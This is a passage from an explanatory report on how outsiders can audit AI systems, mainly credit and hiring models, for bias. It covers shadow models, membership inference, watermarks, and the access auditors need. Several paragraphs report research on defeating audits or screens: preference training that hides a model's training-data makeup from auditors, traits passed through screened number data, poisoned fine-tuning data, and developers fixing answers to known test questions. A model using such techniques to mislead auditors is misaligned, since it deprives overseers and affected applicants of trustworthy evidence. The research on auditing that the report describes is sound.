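The auditor trains a shadow model on the reference population, then trains a simple classifier to tell the shadow model from the audited model by their accuracy on batches of test cases. Suppose the company trained the audited model only on men. That model will probably be more accurate than the shadow model on men and less accurate on women. A classifier that treats high accuracy as the sign of the audited model will then be right more often on men than on women. The audit's score is the difference between the classifier's success rates on men and on women.

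Even two models trained on samples from the same population will differ somewhat by chance. The auditor therefore runs a control experiment, replacing the company's model with one trained on the reference population, calculating the score, and repeating this with fresh samples. Juarez and colleagues did so 50 or 100 times, depending on the data. They treated an audited model's score as evidence only if it exceeded 90% of the control scores, which sets the false-positive rate at 10%.

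The main result is an AUC (area under the curve) of 80% to 100% across four experiments, each with one group entirely missing from the training data. AUC is the chance that the audit will score a randomly chosen model trained on skewed data higher than a randomly chosen model trained on balanced data, so 50% is guessing and 100% is perfect. For models that recognise gender, the AUC was 80% when the missing group was non-White faces and almost 100% when it was older faces. It was 100% for a model that sets doses of the drug warfarin, trained without Asian patients, and 99% for a model that predicts income, trained without women.

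Companies rarely leave a group out completely, so Juarez and colleagues also tested smaller shortfalls. In the table, the group should have made up half of the data, and "detected" is the share of skewed models that the audit flagged.

| Group's actual share | Income model: AUC | Income model: detected | Warfarin model: AUC | Warfarin model: detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 99% | 98% | 100% | 100% |
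| 10% | 90% | 80% | 92% | 82% |
| 20% | 71% | 41% | 63% | 38% |
| 30% | 59% | 24% | 58% | 24% |
| 40% | 50% | 15% | 49% | 12% |

The audit is good at detecting when a group is missing or nearly missing from the training data. A company whose data were 20% women would pass more often than not, and at 40% women the audit is no better than guessing.

A positive result is also weaker evidence than the detection rate suggests. Suppose an auditor tests 100 companies, ten of which have training data with only 10% women. The audit flags eight of those ten, but with a false-positive rate of 10% it also flags nine of the other 90, so fewer than half of the 17 flagged companies have the imbalance. Juarez and colleagues did not try to estimate how common such imbalances are in commercial models, so nobody can yet say how often a flag would be right.

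They also tested a shortcut many people would try first, assuming that the group with less accurate predictions is underrepresented in the training data. This worked very well for the face models but failed for the income model, where its AUC was 11%, far worse than guessing. The income model was slightly more accurate for women even when they made up only 10% of its training data. A shortage of records doesn't always create a gap in accuracy, and a gap can have other causes.

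#### What the auditor has to know

The assumption about the size of the training set mattered least. In a gender-recognition experiment, the audit still worked when the auditor had an eighth as much data, but not with a sixteenth. The algorithm matters more. In a version of the income experiment with seven algorithms, AUC ranged from 43% for a decision tree to 89% for gradient boosting, a method that combines many small trees. For logistic regression, the traditional choice for credit scores, it was 73%.

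The assumption that a reference population is available would probably be the hardest to satisfy in lending. To train shadow models, an outsider would need thousands of loan records with features like the lender's, repayment labels and each borrower's group, which few people outside the industry have. The records would also have to resemble the lender's own market, because the audit tests whether the model was trained on data from the reference population, and a lender could have innocent reasons for using data from a different one.

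Juarez and colleagues tested one such reason. They trained gender-recognition models on a mixture of two photo collections while keeping young and old faces balanced, and the audit flagged only 8% of the models, about as many as expected by chance. They did not test labels that were wrong for only one group. Such labels would also make a model behave oddly on that group and normally on the other, so the audit could plausibly mistake the lender's second history for the first.

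An auditor could also train shadow models to test for wrong labels, since Suri and Evans's definition allows any two candidate descriptions of the data. But the auditor would have to guess which labels were wrong and in what way. The comparison would show only which guess fits better, and both could be wrong.

### What a language model's outputs suggest

A model that writes text gives an auditor more to study than one that returns only a score or a yes-or-no decision. In *Can We Infer Confidential Properties of Training Data from LLMs?*, Huang, Yadav and colleagues (2025) introduced a test called PropInfer. They fine-tuned (further trained) three open language models on conversations between patients and a doctor. They set the share of female patients at 30%, 50% or 70%, then tried to recover that share.

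The researchers' simpler method needs only black-box access. They gave each model three openings, such as a patient greeting the doctor and saying they have a medical question, and had it write 2,000 texts from each. Another language model labelled the patient's gender in each text, and the researchers counted the labels.

The accuracy of the estimates depended on how the models were fine-tuned. When the models were trained to reproduce whole conversations, the estimates were off by 0.6 to 5.6 percentage points on average. When they were trained to produce only the doctor's answers, the average error reached 47 points in the worst case. Gender usually shows in the patients' messages, and a model trained only on answers learns little about writing those messages, so it probably relies on what it learned before fine-tuning. The original models described women in 63% to 68% of cases, and the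 errors were largest when the true share of women was 30%.

Shadow models helped with the harder case, models trained only on answers. The researchers fine-tuned several models at each of seven known shares, counted how often words such as "female" and "ovaries" appeared in the outputs, and trained a second model to convert those counts into a share. This reduced the average errors to between 7 and 22 points, but the method requires similar conversations and knowledge of the original model. When the researchers built their shadow models from the wrong original model, errors at the 30% and 70% shares rose from about 7 points to 20.

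Asking a model directly for the percentage worked badly. The answers were usually close when the true share was 50% but far off when it was 30% or 70%, as you would expect if the model answered "about half" whatever its training data.

The outputs can also understate a topic the model tends to avoid. In another experiment, about 10.6% of the conversations concerned childbirth, and even after training on whole conversations, the models' outputs missed that figure by 4.6 to 7 percentage points. The researchers suspect that earlier safety training had made the models reluctant to write about pregnancy and abortion. An auditor who counted outputs might conclude that the data included no pregnant patients when it included thousands.

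#### Changing the outputs without changing the data

A year later, several of the same researchers showed how a company could deliberately change such an estimate. In *Alignment Defends LLMs from Property Inference Attacks*, Huang, Yadav and colleagues (2026) started with the fine-tuned medical models and applied preference training, which rewards a model for some outputs over others. They wanted women to make up 50% of the patients each model described, whatever the true share in its training data. They rewarded texts about female patients if the model described women less often than that, and texts about male patients if it described women more often.

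For models trained on whole conversations, preference training raised the counting method's average error from 3.5 points to between 14 and 17, depending on the type of training. Always guessing 50% would have been off by about 13 points. The models answered medical questions as well as before, and the original data had not changed. Some trace of that data remained, since the shadow-model method was off by only 7 to 8 points, up from about 3.

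An older defence is to remove records until the training data have the desired makeup, such as 50% women. This actually changes the data, so an auditor who estimates 50% women is right. After preference training, the same estimate could be 20 points wrong. The researchers present their method as protection for confidential data, but acknowledge that it could also hide demographic biases that ought to be public.

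A company might have the same effect without meaning to hide anything. Developers use preference training for many purposes, and a developer who used it to make a chatbot describe men and women equally often would also make the chatbot's outputs a poor guide to its earlier training data.

### Tracing a single record

Some disputes are about whether particular records were used in training. An auditor might suspect that a lender trained its model on the decisions of one notorious branch. *What Really is a Member?* (2025) describes a situation in which a company wants to show that it did use records from a minority group. Membership inference means using a model to infer whether a given record was in its training data. It relies on models tending to fit their training records better than new ones. If a model predicts a past borrower's outcome with unusual confidence, that borrower's record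 may have been in the training data.

To call the confidence unusual, the auditor has to know how confident the model would have been without that record. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, argue that this is why membership inference cannot prove that a company used someone's data. The auditor needs to know the test's false-positive rate, which is

FPR = Pr[ T(f, x) is in S ], for models f trained without x

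where x is the record, T is a measurement such as the model's error on x, and S is the range of results that the auditor treats as proof. Estimating this probability would mean training the company's model again, many times, without the record. An outsider doesn't have the rest of the data or the exact training procedure, and retraining a large language model even once would cost too much.

Researchers have tried to avoid retraining by testing the model on records too recent to be in its training data. But recent records also differ from older ones in other ways. A news article from 2024 can mention events that an article from 2020 could not, and loan applications from the two years reflect different interest rates. A model may fit the older records better for that reason alone. Using only records from just before and just after the company's cutoff date reduces the problem, but the company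 may have collected its data much earlier than the date it announced.

A cleverer approach compares a published text with versions that the author could have published but didn't. This can still wrongly suggest that a model was trained on the text. Zhang and colleagues imagine that J.K. Rowling picked her hero's name at random and could equally have called him Leo Osborne. A model that wasn't trained on the novels would still rate "Harry Potter" as much more likely, because its training data would include reviews, encyclopedia pages and fan sites. In *SoK*, a survey of what language models memorise, Hartmann, Suri and colleagues (2023) similarly note that a correct answer doesn't show memorisation, because it may come from reasoning or from a fabrication that happens to be right.

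Near-duplicate records, which are common in credit files, create another difficulty. In *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks*, Rezaei and Liu (2022) describe a trial in which an auditor shows a judge a list of records that a company supposedly used. The company then produces similar records that it certainly did not use, and the auditor's test flags those too. In their image experiments, the false-positive rate on such similar records was up to several thousand times the rate on the whole dataset. They conclude that the tests are better at recognising types of records than individual records, and that investigators could use them to decide where to look for further evidence.

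*What Really is a Member?* also shows that someone who plants suitable data in a training set can make a membership test give false answers. In its example of a fairness audit, an adversary plants records close to those of a minority group. The test then wrongly indicates that the company left out the group's real records, and the honest company loses credibility.

### From one record to a collection

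Even an auditor who had the missing comparison would identify few individual records. In *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) created nearly ideal conditions for identifying them. They repeated a stage of the official training of OLMo 2 1B, a language model whose training data and procedure are public, inserting one document chosen at random from each of 7,814 pairs of similar documents. The official model, trained in the same order on otherwise identical data, showed what would have happened without the insertions.

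On documents that the model had seen only once, the basic comparison had an AUC of 77%. With the threshold set to wrongly flag 1% of unused documents, it caught 3.8% of the used ones. A refined measurement with separate thresholds for each type of source raised this to 31%. With research papers, the test caught most of the used documents once the model had seen them somewhere between four and eight times.

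Training on a collection of documents is much easier to detect. Thirteen matched pairs gave an 80% chance of detecting that the model had trained on a set of documents, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. Without the exact counterfactual model, an auditor would need 14 pairs if they used a model trained on the same data in a different order, or 87 if they used an earlier published version of the model. After the developer's full programme of instruction and preference training, 89% of the average effect remained, though that programme was not designed to hide anything, unlike the preference training that shifted the gender ratios.

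This is encouraging for the auditor who suspects that a lender trained its model on a whole branch's decisions, since that suspicion concerns a collection. But the auditor would need similar decisions that the lender had certainly not used and a close copy of the lender's model, and auditors of proprietary systems seldom have either. *Provable Training Data Identification for Large Language Models* (2025) also focuses on sets rather than single records, and aims to limit the risk of false identifications among the records it selects.

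### Evidence that can support an accusation

Zhang and colleagues propose three kinds of evidence with a false-positive rate that an outsider can calculate or at least bound. The first is a canary, a random string that the owner of some data hides in them before publishing. Say the owner picks one string at random from 1,000 and later checks how familiar the model finds each of the 1,000. If the model never trained on the chosen string, its ranking has nothing to do with the owner's choice, so the string is equally likely to land anywhere. The chance that it lands in the top k of N strings is at most

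FPR ≤ k / N

Counting a place in the top ten as a positive result therefore gives a false-positive rate of at most 1%. This holds only if the choice was random and the string does not affect anything else in the training data, so the string should be meaningless text that no human reader would notice or quote.

The second is a watermark. The owner uses a secret random key to divide words into a "green" list and a "red" list, then produces text that slightly favours green words. A model trained on this text will tend to favour them too. In one illustration, a passage contained 28 green words when about nine would be expected by chance. Chance would produce that result less than once in ten trillion tries. The method can work even when only 5% of the training text carries the watermark.

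The third is extraction, getting the model to reproduce a long and distinctive passage word for word. If a short prompt could plausibly lead to a vast number of continuations, a model that had never seen the passage would be very unlikely to produce that one. The false-positive rate is roughly the number of prompts tried divided by the number of plausible continuations. Nobody can count the continuations exactly, but for a few unpredictable sentences the number is enormous. Continuing "1 2 3 4" with "5 6 7 8" is not evidence that a model trained on a particular text, because the sequence is easy to predict without having seen that text.

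All three methods work much better on text than on credit files. A scoring model that uses a dozen numerical features has no field that could hold a hidden string, and it doesn't write passages. Canaries and watermarks also have to be in the data before the company collects it, so they don't help with a model that is already in use.

These methods can prove that a company used certain data, but in the lender's first history the records were missing. Failing to detect a record is poor evidence that it was absent, because the tests miss many records that were used. In the second history, everyone may agree that the lender used the records but disagree about whether their labels were right. To settle that, an auditor would have to compare the labels with what the borrowers paid.

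## Whether training data predict a system's decisions

An auditor who has the training data can try to predict the system's decisions from it. If few of the records describe women, or the labels on those records are too harsh, the model will probably treat women worse. But to predict a particular decision, the auditor also has to know which records bear on it and what the developer did with them.

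### Stable Diffusion and its training images

Stable Diffusion, a model that makes pictures from written prompts, allows a fairly direct test because its training set, LAION, is public. The model learned from the English part of LAION, which has 2.3 billion captioned images from the web. In *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*, Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2023) compared the share of women in the training images for 62 occupations with the share in the model's output.

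For the training data, the researchers searched the captions for each occupation and randomly selected 500 of the matching images. For the output, they used four prompts, such as "A photo of the face of an engineer" and "A photo of an engineer at work", and generated 500 images per prompt for each occupation. Software discarded images that didn't show exactly one face. CLIP, a model that matches images to text, then classified each person as a man or a woman, and the researchers dropped any image if CLIP was less than 90% confident.

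They were looking for bias amplification, which means that a model's output is more skewed than its training data. For one occupation they measured it as

A = |G − 50| − |T − 50|

where G is the percentage of women in the generated images and T the percentage in the training images. Women made up 25% of the engineers in the training images and 10% of those the model generated, so A is 40 − 25, or 15 percentage points. Across all occupations and prompts the average was 12.57 points. An auditor who had counted the women in LAION would have badly underestimated the skew in the output.

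Most of that gap arose because the comparison included captions that differed from the prompts. About 60% of the captions included the person's gender, while the prompts never did, and people tend to mention gender when it is unexpected. Gender appeared in the captions for 68% of the female mechanics but only 30% of the male ones. Among engineers, women appeared in 40% of the images whose captions included gender and 10% of those whose captions didn't. The prompts resemble the captions without gender words, and compared with those captions, the model did not amplify the bias.

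The same word could also have different meanings in captions and prompts. Many of the people captioned "president" in LAION run companies or basketball teams, but the model mostly drew heads of state. The researchers therefore used a text model to select the 500 captions closest in wording to each prompt. The table shows the amplification remaining after each adjustment, in percentage points.

| Training captions counted | "Photo of the face" prompt | "Portrait photo" prompt | Average of all four prompts |
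|---|---|---|---|
| Any that mention the occupation | 10.24 | 17.57 | 12.57 |
| Those without gender words | 6.49 | 13.58 | 8.66 |
| Those closest to the prompt | 3.59 | 12.62 | 6.76 |
| Those closest to the prompt, without gender words | 1.11 | 8.72 | 4.35 |

Together the adjustments removed about two-thirds of the apparent amplification. When the researchers used the training captions as prompts, only 0.68 points remained. Many of those captions specify a gender, which makes low amplification easier to achieve, but amplification was still only 2.05 points for captions without gender words.

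Anyone who tries enough subsets of the data may be able to make amplification disappear. This is less of a worry here because Seshadri and colleagues chose their subsets by the wording of the captions, not by who was in the pictures, though the text model they used may have gender associations of its own. A bigger limitation is that they left out occupations that leaned towards one gender in training and the other in the output, for which the data were the worst guide. Whatever explains the amplification, only 10% of the people shown to a user who asks for "an engineer" are women.

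So the answer depends on which part of the data the auditor treats as relevant, and for a lender this choice could easily determine the result. Suppose the student lender's old files cover two products. Refinancing loans default 4% of the time and new student loans 14% of the time, in every group. If 80% of group B's loans were new student loans, against 20% of everyone else's, the overall default rate is 12% for group B and 6% for the rest. An auditor who saw only those overall rates would expect a refinancing model to score group B lower, but the default rates give no basis for doing so if the model's inputs include the product for each record.

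Even with the right captions, the gender balance of the images depends on how the prompt is worded. "A portrait photo of an attorney" produced mostly men and "A photo of an attorney at work" produced mostly women, so no single count of attorneys in LAION could have predicted both. Stable Diffusion also uses CLIP to encode its prompts, and nobody outside OpenAI can inspect CLIP's training data.

### How much of the bias a count can predict

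For a broader comparison, Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025), in *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, used software to label the apparent gender and ethnicity of nearly 200 million people in an earlier, smaller LAION collection. Then, for more than 2,000 words such as "sailor" and "homeowner", they compared the share of women in the matching images with how strongly a model associated the word with women. The share of women in the images accounted for 57% to 71% of the variation in these associations in a version of CLIP trained on that collection, depending on the test photographs, and for about 64% in Stable Diffusion.

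These figures are high for such a simple count, but they measure the pattern across words, not the size of the bias. If a model exaggerated every skew in its data by the same factor, the data would account for 100% of the variation, yet predictions taken directly from the data would be wrong for every word. The researchers also tried to predict racial bias, but too few captions about the relevant roles came with pictures of people who weren't White, and the results were inconclusive.

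Some of the rest may come from how a model is built. In *Generated Bias*, Mandal, Leavy and Little (2024) compared Stable Diffusion v2 and OpenAI's DALL-E 2, two models they describe as having similar training data. They measured gender associations in the text that each model starts from and in the finished images. For "doctor" the two measurements were almost the same, but for "beautician" the images were more skewed than the text in both models, especially Stable Diffusion. They attribute the difference to the image-making stage, but that stage also learned from images, so their measure can't separate the effects of its design from those of its data.

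### One dataset, many models

Two equally accurate models can make their mistakes on different people. Suppose 500 people apply from each of two groups, and 300 in each would repay. One model wrongly refuses 30 applicants who would repay from each group and makes no other mistakes, so it approves 270 from each and has an impact ratio of 1. The other model's only mistakes are wrongly refusing 60 applicants from group B, so it approves 300 from group A and 240 from group B, for a ratio of 0.80. Both models are right about 94% of applicants, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have no reason to prefer either.

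Training a neural network twice on the same records can produce different models, because training starts from random weights and usually goes through the records in random order. Many sets of weights fit the records about equally well, and the starting point affects which set training arrives at. Predictions tend to vary most for small groups, because fewer records constrain them.

Hays, Laufer and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, trained about 4 million models to see how much results vary. They drew samples of 3,000 records from three public datasets, which stood in for decisions on credit, employment and mortgages. They trained thousands of models on each sample, using logistic regression and two methods based on decision trees. Accuracy usually differed by less than 5% between the best and worst models, but the gap between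 the groups' selection rates often differed by about 20%.

That 20% is the distance between the most extreme of thousands of models, and two picked at random would usually be much closer. Each model also learned from a different random part of the 3,000 records. This matters a good deal for logistic regression, which normally gives the same weights every time if the records are the same. Hays and colleagues expect less variation at real lenders, which may have millions of records. After about 60 models, training another one reduced the gap by only hundredths of a percent, so a lender may not need to train thousands.

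Neural networks trained on the same data can still behave very differently. *Tracing LLM Bias across Training*, by Yahia, Zhou and colleagues (2026), compares ten small language models that differ only in their random seed, the number that fixes the random choices in training. Their overall scores on a test of stereotypes were within 4 percentage points of each other, but their scores for stereotypes about physical appearance ranged over 19 points. The least biased seed on one test was not the least biased on another, so choosing a seed that scores well is not much of a remedy for bias.

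*An Empirical Investigation into Benchmarking Model Multiplicity for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) reports a similar result for face images. The models' overall accuracy ranged only from 92.05% to 93.17%, while their accuracy for older Asian people ranged from 88.46% to 98.08%. This result needs more cautious interpretation because the last two figures are exactly what 46 and 51 correct answers out of 52 would give, so the whole range may reflect a difference of five photographs.

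The developer's deliberate choices also affect a system's decisions. *Selecting for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2025) found that five types of algorithm applied to mortgage data differed in accuracy and in how much their results changed when race was added as a feature. The cutoff can matter as much as any of these choices, since lowering it was enough to raise the student lender's impact ratio above 0.8.

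#### Compression

Developers often shrink a finished model so that it runs on cheaper hardware, either by deleting weights (pruning) or by storing each one less precisely (quantization). Hooker, Moorosi and colleagues (2020), in *Characterising Bias in Compressed Models*, trained a network to recognise blond hair in photographs of celebrities and then pruned 95% of its weights. Accuracy fell only from 94.73% to 93.39%, but the rate at which the network wrongly labelled people blond rose by 49.54% for men and 6.32% for women.

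The increases look smaller in absolute terms. The rate rose from 0.93% to about 1.4% for men and from 4.12% to about 4.4% for women, so women still had the higher rate. The network also missed more people who really were blond. That increase was larger for women, from 19% to about 27%, though the network had missed most blond men even before pruning. An auditor with the training data could have guessed that the network would do poorly on blond men, since they made up 0.85% of the images and blond women 14%. The data alone would not have shown how much worse pruning would make the problem, or that pruning would affect women too.

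Compressing a language model can change many of its answers without changing its average bias score. Hua, Lotfi and Chen (2026), in *Investigating Social Bias Changes in Quantized Large Language Models*, tested ten models and 50 compressed versions of them. Up to 21% of responses switched between biased and unbiased while the overall score stayed about the same. Bias rose by up to 18.6% for some social groups and fell by up to 14.1% for others. Answers the original model gave with low confidence were the most likely to switch. Marcuzzi, Ning and colleagues (2025), in *How Quantization Shapes Bias in Large Language Models*, found that compression slightly increased stereotyping on average when models write text, especially when the compression was heavy. An audit of the original model may therefore not hold for the compressed version that customers use.

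### Whether to fix the data or the model

Sara Hooker, who led the pruning study while at Google, drew on this kind of evidence to criticise the belief that a model merely reflects the bias in its data. *Moving Beyond "Algorithmic Bias Is a Data Problem"* (Hooker, 2021) argues that developers choose a model's design, that some designs do more harm than others, and that changing the design can be "less burdensome than comprehensive data collection".

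According to *Bias in the Machine?*, she argues against relying on better data because developers would have to know in advance which attributes are connected with the harm and have complete, reliable labels for them. Most US lenders lack such labels for race and have to guess it. *On the relationship between research parasites and fairness in machine learning* adds that a perfectly balanced dataset is often impossible to get, because records about people reflect the inequalities of their society. A developer can instead penalise unfairness during training, though someone still has to choose how to measure it.

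In interviews and a survey for *Improving fairness in machine learning systems* (2018), many people who build commercial systems said their teams considered the training data, not the model, the most important place to intervene. About a fifth of those surveyed had tried to fix a fairness problem in a product. The most common remedy was collecting more data, which 73% of that group had done. About two-thirds of respondents had some control over the data their teams collected, whereas much fairness research had treated the dataset as fixed.

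The 2018 survey doesn't show that the popular remedy works, and it predates the large language models that many companies now buy ready-made. But despite Hooker's argument, the practitioners are right that a better design can't supply information the records lack. Blattner and Nelson ran into this limit when they tried to repair credit scores for people with little credit history. In the hospital study, changing the labels while keeping the same algorithm nearly doubled the share of Black patients selected.

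The cause of a bias and the best place to fix it can also differ. Pruning made the hair classifier worse at recognising blond men, yet adding photographs of blond men might be the cheapest fix. A lender might change the cutoff to correct for a fault in its records. For a system trained on a company's own records, the data are probably still the first place to look, as long as someone then tests the finished model.

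### Where a language model picks up a bias

A lender that uses a language model to assess applications may not have trained it on any loans. *Hidden in the Reasons* (2026) tested four language models on mortgage applications that were identical except for the neighbourhood. Llama-3.1-8B denied 54.7% of the New York applications when they came from a Hispanic neighbourhood and 34.0% when the same applications came from a White one, while Mistral-7B showed almost no difference. An auditor could therefore find no flaws in a lender's own files and still not know whether its model decides differently by neighbourhood.

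A language model gets its behaviour in stages. In pretraining, it learns to predict the next word in a very large body of text. In fine-tuning, the developer trains it further on a smaller set of examples, such as good answers to questions, and often rewards it for the answers people prefer. Finally, whoever deploys it gives it instructions, usually in a system prompt that the model receives before each conversation.

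#### Tracing stereotypes to pretraining

Yahia and colleagues tested more than 780 saved versions of models from different points in training to find out when stereotypes appear. They gave each version pairs of sentences, such as "Italy is known for being full of lazy people" and the same sentence with "diligent", and recorded how often it rated the stereotype as more likely, where 50% is neutral. In OLMo 2 1B, a small model with public training data, nearly all the increase in this score came in the first 7% of pretraining, around when the model was becoming competent at ordinary language. Fine-tuning changed the overall score very little.

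The researchers also checked whether the stereotypes matched the training text. For each pair, they calculated whether the word for the group appeared with the stereotyped word or with its opposite more often than chance would predict. The model's preferences began to follow these patterns early in pretraining and still did after fine-tuning.

In a further experiment, the researchers added noise to the part of the input that named the group, which weakened the stereotyped preference. They then restored the original internal signals at one point at a time to see where the preference came back. In the fine-tuned model, signals copied from the model before fine-tuning restored the preference about as well as the fine-tuned model's own signals did. Fine-tuning therefore seems to have left the internal basis of the stereotype mostly intact, though it changed the strength of some preferences. Stereotypes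 about professions became 14.1% stronger in OLMo 2 and 8.9% weaker in Llama 3.2.

*Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion about cognitive biases, which are systematic errors of judgment. The researchers swapped the fine-tuning data between two families of models. The models' patterns of error still depended more on the underlying pretrained model than on the fine-tuning data.

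Yahia and colleagues conclude that developers need to intervene during pretraining to remove bias effectively. That is plausible for the associations they measured, at least in models of up to 13 billion weights, the largest they tested. But they measured which sentences a model rates as more likely, not decisions such as rejecting an applicant, and a model could keep an association without acting on it. They had considered testing the models with questions, but early versions of the models often couldn't give a valid answer.

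#### What later stages can change

Fine-tuning can matter much more when it teaches a model a specific task. *How do datasets, developers, and models affect biases in a low-resourced language?* (2025) covers models that developers fine-tuned to judge whether Bengali text is positive or negative. The same pretrained model could favour one gender or another depending on the fine-tuning dataset. The preference training that changed how often medical chatbots described women is another example.

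Instructions can change a model's decisions without further training. Karvonen and Marks found this when they added details about the employer to a hiring prompt. To predict the resulting gaps between groups, an auditor would have needed the employer's prompt as well as the pretraining text.

Even changes to the pretraining data have effects that are hard to predict. Yahia and colleagues compared 25 models trained with the same settings on different collections of text. Removing Reddit posts moved gender scores closer to neutral on two tests but moved race scores in opposite directions. Keeping only the documents that a quality filter ranked in the top 10% raised the stereotype score by 3.70 points for one collection and lowered it by 1.85 for another. A mixture of two collections produced a higher score than either did alone.

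Some of these differences may be due to chance. The comparison used only one model per collection, and the ten models that differed only in their seed typically varied by about a point around their average. A change of 1.85 points could easily come from the seed alone. The rise of 3.70 points is less likely to be chance, but confirming it would take several models per collection.

### Data in which a reviewer sees nothing wrong

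Companies often screen training data by removing records with offensive or dangerous content. This does little about stereotypes that lie in the proportions of the data. A photograph of a male engineer is unobjectionable on its own, so a reviewer who checks photographs one at a time could approve a collection in which 90% of engineers are men. Counting them would reveal the problem, but some traits can pass from data to a model even when the data contain nothing obvious to count.

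Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, studied an odd effect that other researchers had reported in 2025. The experimenter tells one language model, the "teacher", that it loves wolves, and has it continue lists of three-digit numbers. Software deletes any answer that contains more than numbers. The experimenter then fine-tunes a "student" model on 10,000 of the remaining answers and asks it in 50 different ways about things like its favourite animal. The student sometimes says "wolf" far more often than before, although its fine-tuning data never mention wolves.

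Nief and colleagues found that the effect is fragile. They fine-tuned the students with LoRA, a common method that saves computation by training a small addition to the model's weights and leaving the original weights unchanged. The trait was strongest when the addition was of intermediate size, though the best size varied by animal, and it disappeared when the researchers retrained all the weights. It did not appear in Llama 3.1. Earlier researchers had also found the effect in OpenAI's models, but the fine-tuning method for those models is not public, so it isn't clear how far the explanation extends.

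The trait also depended on the system prompt. Before fine-tuning, the model mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers. In one setup, the student did so in 50.4% of answers when it had the same system prompt as in training, but in only 12.9% with no system prompt. Students trained under a prompt that called them ChatGPT mentioned wolves in up to 97.9% of answers under that prompt and in about 1% under one that called them Qwen, the model's real name. Testing the student with the wrong prompt would therefore have missed the trait, as would reading the numbers.

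A fondness for wolves is harmless, and Nief and colleagues did not test whether a preference for one group of applicants would spread in the same way. Other work suggests the problem with screening is more general. *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso et al., 2026) showed that training data can pass a safety screen and still make a model misbehave. *Diluting Poisoned Fine-Tuning Data Can Strengthen Its Effect* (Clarke et al., 2026) found that harmful data can become more dangerous when mixed with clean data.

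There may be ways to detect such data without reading them. Nief and colleagues cite research that traced the animal preferences to the digits where the teacher's prediction differed from the student's. When the researchers left those digits out of the fine-tuning, the preferences did not pass to the student. Finding the digits requires access to both models, which an auditor who receives only a file of numbers does not have.

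## How much access an auditor needs

Every test described so far requires something from the company, whether a file of decisions, permission to submit applications, the model's weights or the training records. Companies have reasons to give as little access as they can, so auditors and regulators need to know how much is enough.

Casper and colleagues argue that black-box access, which lets an auditor submit inputs and see outputs, is insufficient for a rigorous audit. An AI system accepts far more inputs than anyone can try, so the auditor has to guess which ones matter. The auditor can find faults this way but can't prove there are none. The auditor also can't test parts of the system separately, such as a filter that blocks some answers before users see them. And a developer who knows the test questions can correct the answers to them without fixing the underlying flaw.

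Deeper access can help an auditor test, for example, whether a chatbot adjusts its answers to the user's politics. With queries alone, the auditor can only collect conversations and look for pandering. With the model's internal signals, the auditor can train a classifier to predict from them whether the user is conservative or liberal. If the classifier does no better than chance, the chatbot probably lacks the information it would need to treat the two groups differently. An auditor could run the same check for an applicant's sex. A successful prediction would show only that the model has the information, not that it uses it.

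Casper and colleagues also want auditors to see the results of the company's own tests, so they can look for problems the company hasn't checked for and see what it did about those it found. They worry that a weak audit can be worse than none, because it may lead people to trust a system without good reason.

Cen and Alur compare what an auditor could learn from the training data, the training procedure, the untrained model's design and the finished model. Only the finished model gives conclusive evidence about how the system behaves, because the other three are each compatible with many finished models. One of their examples is Facebook, which around 2017 gave emoji reactions five times as much weight as "likes" in a formula that ranked users' posts. Its data scientists later found that posts drawing angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation. An auditor who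 read only the training procedure could have questioned the weight early on, but could not have predicted exactly what users would see.

Cen and Alur agree that black-box access, their minimum, isn't always sufficient, since it reveals nothing about a developer's intentions or reasons.

### Letting the hypothesis decide

To decide what further access an audit needs, Cen and Alur suggest writing the question as a hypothesis test. For a gap in approval rates, the two hypotheses are

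H₀: |s₁ − s₂| ≤ η  and  H₁: |s₁ − s₂| > η

where s₁ and s₂ are the two groups' approval rates and η is the largest gap that the law or the auditor tolerates. The auditor presumes H₀, that the lender complies, and drops it only if the evidence is strong enough to keep the risk of a false accusation below a chosen level. The auditor then asks what evidence could do that. For this hypothesis, the system's decisions and a realistic set of applicants are enough. For the hypothesis that wrong labels caused the gap, the auditor needs the labels.

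The choice of presumption also affects how much a company will want to share. Suppose the tolerated gap is 10 percentage points, the auditor accepts a 5% risk of wrongly rejecting the presumption, and one group's approval rate is 60%.

| Observed gap | Records per group | Auditor presumes compliance | Auditor presumes a violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 100 | Pass | Fail |
| 5 points | 2,000 | Pass | Pass |
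| 15 points | 100 | Pass | Fail |
| 15 points | 2,000 | Fail | Fail |

With 100 records per group, chance can easily move the gap by 7 points in either direction, so the auditor can't reject a presumption of compliance or a presumption of violation. If the auditor presumes compliance, a lender with a 15-point gap does best by handing over as few records as it can. If the auditor presumes a violation, a lender with a 5-point gap has good reason to hand over more. Cen and Alur think the choice of presumption should depend on who ought to bear the burden of proof.

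The disagreement is narrower than it first looks. Much of the evidence in Casper and colleagues' paper concerns rare or hidden failures in large models, where the auditor doesn't know what to look for. Cen and Alur are right that an auditor who only wants to know whether approval rates differ can usually do without the weights. Casper and colleagues have the stronger argument when the auditor has found a gap and wants to explain it.

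### Trade secrets and privacy

Companies object that auditors could leak valuable technology or personal data, which is a reasonable worry even with black-box access. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) cites research in which people used only queries to infer characteristics of a model, extract training data or train an imitation. Some laws also protect secrecy. Cen and Alur quote California's privacy act, whose section on risk assessments does not require a business to divulge trade secrets.

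Casper and colleagues reply that an auditor can study a model without taking a copy away. The company can run the auditor's software on its own servers and return only the results. It can give the auditor a mock model and mock data to develop a test with, then run the finished test on the real ones. Or it can bring auditors to its offices, as nuclear sites admit the International Atomic Energy Agency's more than 300 inspectors. Financial auditors already work under confidentiality clauses and conflict-of-interest rules. Casper and colleagues add that a company's own staff may be a greater risk of leaks than auditors, because competitors regularly try to recruit them.

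Casper and colleagues acknowledge that keeping the weights on the company's servers does not always protect them, because an auditor might reconstruct them from certain internal signals. They suggest letting the company object to a particular request and having someone else decide whether to grant it.

Zaccour and colleagues point out that the EU's data protection law limits personal data to what is necessary for a purpose but also requires the data to be "adequate" for it. Data too poor for a reliable audit would not be adequate. They also note that the EU's Digital Services Act requires a company to justify any restriction on access, and that commercial interest alone is not enough. But that law covers online platforms, not lenders or most employers.

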